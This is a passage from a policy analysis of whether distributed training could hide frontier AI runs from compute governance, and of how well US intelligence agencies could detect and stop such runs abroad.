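All these versions still make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this constraint. Its coordinator updates a fragment as soon as enough sites have reported, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and lets a site that has dropped out rejoin later. With eight groups of chips, the method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

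With this asynchronous version, a government that shut down a few sites would slow the run without stopping it. The method also works with chips of different speeds, and the researchers combined two generations of Google's own chips in one run. That might help a Chinese developer with a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, though combining two companies' chips is harder and the test model had only 2 billion weights.

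### A few giant sites or thousands of small ones

People use "distributed training" for two different arrangements. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reserves the term for training across several data centres under one coordinator, and uses "decentralised" for projects that pool chips from many contributors with nobody in overall charge. For detection, the size of the sites matters more than whether someone is in charge of them all.

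Large companies already link giant data centres because no single location can supply enough electricity. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a much larger run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would exchange gradients after every batch, about every five seconds, over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

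This kind of dispersal would not hide the training, because satellites would find all 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan. Each site draws between 300 and 800 MW, more than Google's entire Omaha data centre, and workers would have to lay thousands of kilometres of cable.

Thousands of small sites on ordinary internet connections would be much harder to find. Satellite images are unlikely to reveal a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, and only electricity records or an insider would expose one with 16.

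A state could also choose a middle option and spread training over dozens of medium-sized sites, using the connections that data centres already have instead of laying new cables. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which it says existing connections can more or less provide.

### What developers have trained over the internet

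The table compares three runs on scattered chips. The computation for Orion-100B follows from the usual approximation of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Chips at one time | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 |
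| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 6.6 × 10^20 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most impressive of these, a run that anyone with eight B200 chips could join. At least 70 participants contributed, about 17 at any one time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. Differences in the training text may explain some of these differences in scores, so the comparison shows only that spreading the training across sites did not greatly harm the model.

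The participants' chips trained for 20 minutes at a time, then paused for about 70 seconds to exchange updates. Lidin and colleagues give download and upload speeds of 500 and 110 Mbps, which look too slow for such a short pause. Each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbps would take ten minutes. The pause makes sense if the speeds were actually in mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times faster. Even with ten-minute pauses, the chips would have worked two-thirds of the time, so slower connections would have delayed the run but not prevented it.

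The Covenant-72B run was tiny by frontier standards. Clark points out in *ImportAI 449* that leading developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do all of the run's computation in under three and a half hours.

In DiLoCo and its variants, every site must hold the whole model, so the memory at each site limits the model's size. Later projects have tried to overcome this limit by giving each site only some of the model's layers and passing intermediate results from one site to the next, a method called pipeline parallelism. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that Macrocosmos used this method to train a model larger than Covenant-72B at about 65% of the speed of chips in one building. The company stopped after two days to save money, having done less than 1/700 of Covenant-72B's computation. *Agora* (2026) describes a similar project, Pluralis-8B,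 which divided a model with 8 billion weights among workers on the internet and, like the Macrocosmos run, was mainly a test of the system.

### Can decentralised projects gather enough chips?

Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible. INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and mild compression, and Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression could allow about 64 times as much computation over the same connections. Overlapping communication with training could allow another fourfold increase. Nobody has tested all these techniques together at scale, and each reduces quality somewhat, but there are enough of them that such training could still be feasible if a few failed.

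It is much less optimistic about decentralised projects finding the chips. At the end of 2025, their largest runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the biggest frontier runs. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in

ln(1,000) / ln(20 / 5) ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, or around the middle of 2031. But rapid growth is easier from a small base, and it may already have slowed. Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much computation, a growth rate close to that of the frontier.

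Epoch AI estimates how far such projects could grow by looking at earlier networks of scattered computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised developers are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

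The shortage of chips is reassuring about hobbyists and start-ups, which have to persuade other people to contribute theirs. It is less reassuring about China, because the government could order companies to contribute their chips, and ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country. Epoch AI's two conclusions therefore have opposite implications for a unilateral halt. Anyone could probably overcome the technical obstacles, while the shortage of chips mainly restrains people who were never likely to build a frontier model.

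### What would a hidden run cost?

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate the cost of a large training run spread over very small sites. In the simulated scenario, each site stays just below MIRI's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and has an internet connection of only 100 Mbps. The developer can train for about two years.

The simulator deducts 2% to 10% of the chips' output for the time between exchanges and about 1% for compression. The largest deduction by far is usually for drift between the copies. Rahman compares training to walking downhill in search of the lowest point. If two copies go down valleys on either side of a hill, averaging their positions may put the shared model on top of the hill.

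Using small sites also makes training less efficient by limiting the model's size. For any amount of computation, there is a best balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text. Small sites have too little memory for a model of the best size, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more text than is ideal.

The last column of the table assumes that the developer ran the same chips in one data centre for two years at 40% of their peak speed.

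| Run after losses from dispersal (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Central run that gives an equally good model (FLOP) | What the same chips could do in one place (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^27 |

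A hidden run of up to 10^25 FLOP, spread over many small sites, looks affordable for a company or a rich individual. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs $3.8 billion of hardware and costs more than 120 times as much as one of 10^25, yet the resulting model is only as good as one trained with about a fifth of that computation in a normal data centre. The same hardware in one place could do about 180 times as much useful training, presumably because most of the chips in the dispersed run would be waiting for data.

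Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" on hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. The simulator does not really support this, because its largest run is equivalent to about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of centralised training, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4 (released in 2023). Better algorithms would make the new model more capable than GPT-4, but they would help developers with ordinary data centres just as much. Rahman's other main finding, that a developer could break the limits in existing laws and proposals, is better supported because those limits are mostly well below the frontier.

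Even that finding relies heavily on extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The 10^26 run is about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B, the largest published DiLoCo-based run. In one arrangement with about 2,000 sites, more cautious assumptions cut the model's effective computation by 49%. Rahman also assumes that the developer will accept two years' risk of exposure and has enough fresh text, which may be false at this scale.

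Some of the errors may go the other way. Covenant-72B compressed its updates about nine times more than the simulator had assumed, with little loss of quality, so Rahman made the simulator more optimistic. Developers also often train small models for longer than the ideal balance suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. The $31 million figure seems believable to within a factor of a few. The $3.8 billion figure is much less certain, and a new technique could reduce it a lot.

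### Countermeasures and the memory limit

Rahman rates six ways to prevent or catch dispersed runs, separately for private groups and for states.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
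| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip register works well against dispersed training because dispersal wastes computing power. A developer who needs several times as many chips has to keep all of them off the register. Whistleblower programmes also become more useful as the number of sites grows. Caps on internet speed would severely slow a dispersed run, but they would also make the internet much worse for everyone else.

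MIRI's draft treaty used only computing speed to determine which groups of chips governments must register. Rahman found that some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the threshold and still hold a large model. In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second test, which requires registration of any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An ordinary research server has about half that.

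According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper estimates a smaller cost increase of about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would bring the total to roughly $46 million. MIRI says the new definition "closes the distributed training loophole", but a determined developer could surely find another $15 million. The extra sites are probably a bigger deterrent than the extra cost, because they require more purchases and involve more people who might reveal the project. Progress in pipeline parallelism could also weaken the limit. Orion-100B has already shown that a large model can run on single chips in different places, though its connections were about ten times faster than those in Rahman's simulations.

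None of the ratings for states assumes that the United States acts alone. The US government could require location checks only on new American chips, and operators of a Chinese site have no reason to obey a memory limit in a treaty that China has not signed. Short-notice inspections need the host country's permission. Without China's cooperation, all three "medium" ratings in the table should probably be "low".

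### Would dispersal help an American company?

An American company would gain little from spreading a training run over many sites. Its existing chips would be on the government's register, and inspectors could account for how those chips were used, wherever they were. To avoid the register, the company would have to buy new chips in secret and recruit people to maintain them at dozens or thousands of sites. If Rahman is roughly right, it would spend billions of dollars on a model worse than the ones it already sells.

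Renting computing power is a more realistic loophole. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a job below the legal threshold. Low-communication training methods make this much easier. As with separate clusters, an agency would have to add up everything each customer rents, which requires cloud companies to identify their customers and report each one's usage.

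Decentralised projects are harder to stop if no company is in charge, because there is nobody a court can order to stop and the other participants can continue when one leaves. So far these projects have been easy to find because they recruit in public, and Covenant-72B recorded its participants on a public blockchain. Most still rely on a company to write the software or coordinate the work. The US government could probably stop the American projects, and the others are far from the frontier at their present scale.

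### How much could a state hide?

A state has better options than those modeled in Rahman's simulator. Tiny sites make sense for someone hiding from a government that can inspect buildings and read electricity meters. A Chinese project would mainly need to avoid detection by American satellites, so it could use far fewer, much larger sites.

The next table estimates how many H100-equivalents such a project would need to finish a run in a year if they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. It assumes 1,000 at each site, few enough that satellites would be unlikely to find the site. The middle column applies Epoch AI's rule that the computation needed rises 1.5-fold with every eightfold increase in sites.

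| Run (FLOP) | Chips if dispersal costs nothing | Chips under Epoch AI's rule | Share of the 1.8 million inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 13,000 | Under 1% |
| 3.5 × 10^26 (largest runs of 2025) | 28,000 | 62,000 | 2% to 3% |
| 10^28 | 790,000 | 4 million | 44% to over 200% |

Spreading training over many small sites works well for the first two runs. They need between 8 and 62 sites, and the Covenant-72B run has already combined updates from up to 20, although the sites were much smaller and so was the model. Each run would also use only a few percent of China's chips, which is well within the error in any estimate of how many it has. Satellite images would be almost useless, so US agencies would have to learn of such a run from an insider or from access to its computers.

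A run of 10^28 FLOP would be harder to hide. Epoch AI's rule probably overstates the losses for very large models, because copies of a larger model drift apart less. But even with no losses, the project would occupy nearly half of China's chips for a year. The government would have to take them from companies that use them to serve customers, and those customers would notice. If the project used sites with 10,000 chips to reduce the losses, satellites could find most of those sites. Analysts might not be able to prove what each site was doing, but they would have good reason to suspect a very large project.

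So dispersal hides training runs at the scale of 2025 from satellites, but is much less useful for far larger runs. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs, but if it takes 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and algorithmic efficiency continues to triple each year, it would take only 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in about three years.

The estimates also assume the developer trains a model from scratch. A state could instead start from a published model and improve it by reinforcement learning, which is easier to disperse because the sites that generate the model's attempts at problems only need to receive new weights from time to time and send back text. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributors' machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Later tests suggested it performed slightly worse than the model it started from, though this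 may have had nothing to do with dispersal. If reinforcement learning provides most of the improvement in future models, a state could hide more of the important training than the table suggests.

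## What would US intelligence agencies need that they lack today?

To verify that foreign training had stopped, US intelligence agencies would have to know where other countries keep their AI chips and spot a forbidden run before it finished. They already collect most of the relevant kinds of information. But judging by public information, they lack a reliable count of China's chips, enough analysts who understand how developers train models, and a system for issuing warnings within weeks. Much of their work is secret, so some of these gaps may be smaller than they look.

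### Who does what now?

| Organisation | Main job | What it could add to a search for foreign runs |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers | Messages, orders and stolen logs |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Recruits foreign sources and analyses information from every agency | Insiders at developers and suppliers |
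| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) | Analyses images, mostly from satellites that a separate agency operates | The location, size and activity of data centres |
| Director of National Intelligence | Sets priorities for the 18 organisations in the intelligence community | A single estimate that draws on all of them |
| Commerce Department | Licenses exports and investigates illegal ones | Records of chip sales |
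| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Commerce | Tests AI models | Judgements about what a foreign model can do and how its developer trained it |

No public order assigns a US intelligence agency to find foreign training runs. The closest is a paragraph in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", from chips and data centres to finished models, and the Secretary of State to plan how to share the findings with allies. The paragraph sets no deadline and no standard for how much the agencies should know. Most of the memorandum is about getting the agencies to use AI. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may be more specific.

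The director, Jay Clayton, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October. (The administration calls AI in general "Super Intelligence".) Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until mid-February to settle how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, will build a system for American laboratories to report hacks and other incidents.

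Foreign training does not seem to be among its concerns. Its focus, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), is using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. It plans to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, but Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists no allied governments among them. Still, the official who sets priorities for spying on foreign AI now also oversees the government's dealings with American developers. If Washington ordered a halt, that would make it easier to compare what foreign and American developers were doing.

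The agencies know something about Chinese developers. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, and listed which models each one targeted. The evidence could have come largely from American companies, which can see who is querying their models, so the accusations do not show that the agencies can see inside a Chinese data centre.

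Other evidence suggests that AI has had to compete with older priorities. SCSP, a Washington think tank on technology and national security, argues in its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* that most collection and analysis still goes to traditional threats. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). They were talking about defence against Chinese spies, but the agencies would need many of the same specialists to spy on Chinese laboratories.

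IFP's 23 recommendations on the automation of AI research include the most detailed plan for closing these gaps. The plan would have the NSA, CIA and FBI collect information on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, the laboratories' computer systems and the companies that maintain them. Staff from the three agencies would work in one place under common leadership. Analysts there and at the NGA would get the raw intercepts and source reports, which agencies often pass on only as summaries. This could matter a lot for AI, because a general analyst might cut a remark about an unstable training run from a summary, while a specialist would see that it revealed the model's size.

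Wider access also makes leaks more likely. The CIA would be reluctant to show raw reports to hundreds more people, especially after losing so many sources in China. This risk may be the main reason the agencies do not already work this way, but IFP does not discuss it in detail.

IFP also wants the agencies to develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which would show where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and how they use them. It wants the monitoring mainly to support agreements, since inspectors cannot check a data centre that nobody has declared. IFP does not propose a unilateral halt, but verifying one would require much the same ability, and without an agreement the agencies would also have to do the inspectors' work.

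### How well have the agencies found hidden weapons programmes?

Secret weapons programmes offer the best evidence of how US intelligence performs when a state hides something important. The table gives five well-known cases.

| Programme | What the agencies missed or got wrong | Time until they had firm knowledge | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | The size of the programme | About 16 years (1973 to 1989) | A defector |
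| Iraq's supposed weapons in 2002 | They described stockpiles that did not exist | About two years to correct the error | A search of the country after the invasion |
| Syria's nuclear reactor | The purpose of a building they had already seen | About six years (2001 to 2007) | Photographs taken inside it |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | Little, though they took years to be sure of its purpose | About three years (2006 to 2009) | Several sources, none of which officials singled out |
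| North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon | A new plant inside a nuclear site they had watched for decades | Up to 18 months (2009 to 2010) | North Korea showed it to a visitor |

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects insiders to expose a secret training run. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. US agencies suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western agencies reportedly underestimated its size tenfold until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute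 in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

Iraq is the clearest case of a false alarm. In October 2002 the agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear programme. The error came partly from an informant known as Curveball, who invented a story about mobile laboratories. Analysts also thought satellite images showed more activity at suspected chemical sites, but an official inquiry later found that the increase may have come from the satellites taking more pictures. An agency that suddenly began watching Chinese data centres much more closely could easily make the same mistake.

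US intelligence agencies had spotted Syria's reactor building but did not know what it was. Syria had covered the reactor with false walls and a false roof, so in satellite images it looked like an ordinary large building in the desert. In 2007 Israel gave the US photographs taken inside, which it had reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer. US analysts then had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. They would face a similar doubt with a data centre, since even good evidence about the building may not show what its owner intends.

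US intelligence succeeded at Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American, British and French agencies watched the plant for several years before their governments revealed it in September 2009. Iran had not installed all the centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) by then, and it did not begin enriching there for another two years. The agencies had so much time because the plant took so long to build.

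North Korea's uranium enrichment plant is the closest example of what a rival might do with an existing data centre. US officials had suspected since 2002 that North Korea was enriching uranium, mainly because of what it bought abroad, but by 2007 they were less sure that the work was continuing. In November 2010 North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, into a building at Yongbyon and showed him about 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea had installed the centrifuges after expelling foreign inspectors in April 2009. American satellites had photographed the site for decades, but they could not photograph equipment inside the building.

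In Syria and at Yongbyon, satellites had shown the buildings, but the agencies still needed somebody who had been inside. Allies also helped a great deal. Britain took in Pasechnik, Israel supplied the Syrian photographs, and British and French agencies contributed to the work on Fordow.

These five cases cannot give a success rate. They are famous partly because something went wrong, and agencies may keep quiet about programmes they found quickly. On the other hand, nobody can count the programmes the agencies never found. The delays are still informative. The shortest was up to 18 months, more than five times as long as a 100-day training run.

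### Where the comparison with data centres fails

In some ways data centres are easier to find than secret weapons facilities. A centrifuge plant the size of Fordow probably needs no more than a few megawatts, while a data centre with 100,000 H100s needs well over 100. Fewer companies sell AI chips than laboratory equipment, so investigators have fewer sellers to watch. Chinese AI companies also publish papers, release models and compete openly for staff, which a secret weapons laboratory would not do.

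Finding another data centre in China would prove very little, because data centres are legal and ordinary. China has many and has no duty to declare any of them to Washington. By contrast, when US intelligence agencies found Iran's secret enrichment plant, its existence was most of the evidence they needed, because Iran had a duty to declare it and few innocent reasons to build it inside a mountain.

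Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the Syrian site nine months after Israel bombed it. Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but the inspectors still found particles of processed uranium in the soil. Computation leaves no such residue, so once an operator has finished a training run and wiped the logs, the chips look the same as they would after a year of serving customers.

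Trained models are also much harder to track than nuclear material. Plutonium and enriched uranium exist in limited amounts and stay dangerous for thousands of years, so agencies that discover a plant late can still usefully search for the material. A trained model is a file, and the developer could have copied it to several places by the time the agencies learned of the training run.

IFP compares the monitoring it wants to the way the agencies track fissile material in support of the IAEA. The comparison is reasonable for chips because, like fissile material, they are hard to make and investigators can count them. It works less well for training, because the same chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work within the same day.

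### Why most alarms would be false

Forbidden runs would be rare, which makes even a good test misleading. Suppose the agencies have a list of 1,000 foreign sites big enough for a forbidden run, and two of them are really carrying one out. A test correctly flags 95% of the real ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. It would then flag

2 × 0.95 + 998 × 0.05 = 1.9 + 49.9 ≈ 52 sites,

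of which about two are real. The chance that any particular flagged site is real is

1.9 / 51.8 ≈ 3.7%.

So even when a test with 95% sensitivity flags a site, the site is probably innocent. A president could not reasonably accuse China on that basis, let alone take stronger action.

The test is much better at clearing sites. Of the 948 sites it does not flag, an expected 0.1 are hiding a run, so each has only about a 1 in 9,500 chance of hiding one. The agencies could use a cheap test to shorten the list and save their best sources for the remaining 52 sites.

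A second source helps enormously if its errors are independent of those of the first. The easiest way to see this is with odds. Before any test, the odds that a site is real are 2 to 998. Each alarm multiplies them by

0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

The table shows what happens if the agencies treat a site as suspect only when every test flags it.

| Tests that must all flag the site | Real sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is real | Chance of missing at least one real site |
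|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 49.9 | 4% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 42% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 93% | 26% |

With three tests, nearly every accusation would be correct, but the agencies would miss at least one of the two runs about a quarter of the time. If they instead investigated every site that either of two tests flagged, they would miss almost nothing but would have to rule out about 97 innocent sites. A government would prefer this second approach if it had to catch every run, but would want few false alarms if it was about to make a public accusation.

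The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the two tests make errors independently. Suppose that half of the 50 innocent sites are bitcoin mines and other places that run at a steady load day and night. A thermal image and a stolen electricity record might both flag them because of that steady load. The second test would then remove only about half of the false alarms, leaving 26 innocent sites and 1.8 real ones. The chance that a flagged site was real would be about 6%, instead of 42%.

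Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies overestimated how much independent evidence they had that Iraq was running mobile biological weapons laboratories. They cited several sources, but the official inquiry found that nearly all the information had come from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. The other reports made the agencies more confident, though they added little evidence.

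The calculation also helps explain why people and photographs from inside have settled so many cases. Suppose an agency's informants would reveal only 30% of real projects but would wrongly accuse just one innocent site in 1,000. Their accusation would multiply the odds that a site held a real project by 300. For a site the first test had already flagged, the chance would rise from 3.7% to about 92%. The informants would still miss most projects, and Curveball is a reminder that nobody knows how often informants are wrong.

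Verifying a halt is harder still, because the agencies would have to show that there were no runs at all. The single test would flag 50 sites if China had stopped and 52 if it were secretly carrying out two runs. The agencies couldn't tell from the number of flagged sites which was the case, so they would have to investigate every one and start again when conditions changed.

### What would the agencies need?

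The table lists what a search for foreign runs would require. "Absent" means that there is no public evidence of the capability.

| Requirement | Status on public evidence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An up-to-date inventory of AI chips | Partial | Commerce has records of legal exports, but smuggled and Chinese-made chips are uncertain |
| Frequent radar images | Existing | Government and commercial satellites already provide them |
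| Frequent thermal images sharp enough to show cooling equipment | Partial | Commercial coverage is new and limited, and the performance of government satellites is secret |
| Sources inside foreign developers | Absent | Any success would be secret |
| Analysts who can judge training methods | Partial | The government has some specialists, spread over several agencies |
| Data from allies | Partial | Close allies share intelligence, but a plan for sharing findings on AI is only beginning |
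| Warning well before a run of a few months ends | Absent | No public body has this task |

The inventory of China's chips would have to be far more accurate than any published estimate. A training run the size of the largest in 2025 might occupy only about 1.6% of those chips for a year, so an agency could rule one out by counting chips only if its error were no larger than that. For a run of 10^28 FLOP, an error of around 40% would be small enough, and that accuracy seems achievable with secret information.

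Congress does not seem to assume that the agencies can follow chips closely. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee approved in May, would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before Commerce licensed an export of advanced AI chips. The assessment would have to cover whether the agencies and American companies could have "near real-time awareness" of chips leaking to other countries. If passed, the bill would make the agencies keep better records of new exports, but it would not help them count the chips already in China or those that Huawei makes.

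Money should not be a serious obstacle to better imagery. To look for sites that stay hot around the clock, the NGA might want a thermal image of each of the 1,000 sites every afternoon and every night, or 200,000 images over a 100-day run. At $500 each, they would cost $100 million, and US intelligence spends more than $100 billion a year. The limits are the number of suitable satellites, cloud cover, and the time analysts need to interpret the results. A House intelligence bill reported to Congress includes a section on buying more commercial imagery and data, so commercial coverage may improve.

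Sources inside developers are the hardest capability to judge from public information. The CIA has openly tried to recruit Chinese officials, including through Mandarin videos released in 2025, but that shows only that it wants more sources. A recruit may take years to reach a position where they know about a secret project, so the CIA would have to start recruiting long before a halt, and junior engineers who leave a laboratory after a year would be of little use.

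The shortage of suitable analysts may be easier to fix. Analysts would need to know how developers currently train models, because a method that moves most of the work onto inference chips changes which sites look suspicious. They would also have to estimate how much computation a dangerous model now takes, and lower that estimate as algorithms improve. People with this knowledge can earn far more at an AI company. The June memorandum therefore ordered officials to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI specialists, and IFP suggests hiring private firms to help.

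CAISI is an obvious place to build this expertise, since it already tests both foreign and American models. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. CAISI would then be the government's main source of expertise on AI, while the NSA concentrated on cybersecurity. But CAISI doesn't collect intelligence. Unless its staff could read what the NSA and CIA collected, they would mostly study models after release, which is too late for a halt.

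Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that hostile states might develop AI by methods quite different from those of private Western companies, so an agency that looked only for training runs resembling OpenAI's could miss theirs. At the end of 2024, they thought it unclear whether the United States was planning the investment needed to detect such threats. They also wanted governments to give one or more institutions the lead in evaluating those threats. The 2026 memorandum partly does this by putting Clayton's office in charge of priorities, although the office depends on other agencies to collect intelligence.

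Zelikow and colleagues argue that the United States should do this work in a coalition. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share signals intelligence with it. A search for chips would depend more on countries outside that group, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore, whose customs records and company sales data show where hardware goes. Some of them might be less helpful during a unilateral halt than under a treaty, because a government would have good reason to withhold its records if Washington were trying to stop its own developers.

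Timing is where the agencies are furthest from what a halt would need. The warning that officials get is

W = T − t_flag − t_confirm,

where T is the length of the run, t_flag is the time until a test flags the site, and t_confirm is the time it takes to investigate. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and satellites flag the site after 14. If ten teams each need a week per site, they will take about 36 days to work through the 52 flagged sites. That leaves 50 days at worst for officials to decide what to do and do it. If the developer only needed 30 days to improve an existing model, the run could be over before the teams reached the right site.

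The agencies could gain time by doing most of the investigation in advance. If they kept a file on every large data centre, recording its owner, chips and usual activity, they would notice a change sooner and explain it faster. Military analysts already use a similar method, called "indications and warning", which IFP proposes extending to Chinese AI. The analysts list the steps that normally come before an attack, such as moving fuel and blood supplies forward, and watch for several of them to happen together. Before a secret training run, a government might pool chips from several companies, cut the capacity those companies offer customers, and move well-known researchers to a new site. The Senate bill includes a section on a warning task force for China and Taiwan, but none of its eleven sections on AI sets up an equivalent for foreign training runs.

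The agencies could find out now how well such a list works. Chinese companies regularly release large models, and their reports often give the number of chips used and sometimes the length of the training run. Analysts could write down their suspicions before each release and check them against the report. The government developed its ability to detect nuclear explosions in a similar way. In Project Vela, which IFP cites as a precedent for research on verifying AI agreements, scientists set off explosions underground and recorded the signals at distant stations. Testing against announced models would be cheaper, but it would probably overstate the agencies' ability to detect hidden training, because companies that plan to announce a model have little reason to hide its training.

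## Could the United States stop a foreign training run it had found?

Suppose US agencies have found a forbidden training run abroad with 50 days left. If the host country depends on American chips, Washington could probably stop the run by threatening to withhold the next shipment. In China, which has its own chips and nuclear weapons, the United States could delay a run but probably not stop it for long, because the developer could continue from a saved copy of the model at another site.

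### Diplomatic pressure

The mildest option is to ask the foreign government to stop the run. President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If the run were in China, American officials might therefore at least know whom to contact.

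A request could work if a Chinese company was training without much attention from its government, or if Beijing was worried about the model. The run would then stay stopped for as long as Beijing wanted. A request would be much less likely to work if Beijing had ordered the project. Chinese officials could say that the chips were serving customers, or ask to see the evidence, and sharing it might expose an American source. They could also use the time to move the work elsewhere.

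The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which persuades someone not to start something, from compellence, which makes them stop. He thought compellence was usually harder, partly because the other side has to give in visibly. Once an agency has found a run, deterrence has already failed, and Washington would have to compel Beijing to stop. It could make giving in easier by keeping the demand private and offering something in return. An offer to halt American training would be valuable, but Washington couldn't make it if it had already stopped unconditionally. The pause Irving prefers, which ends if others do not join, would leave American diplomats something to bargain with.

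### Sanctions and supply cutoffs

Cutting off supply can quickly end a training run on rented chips if the US government can influence the company that rents them out, but it would not interrupt training on chips the developer already owns.

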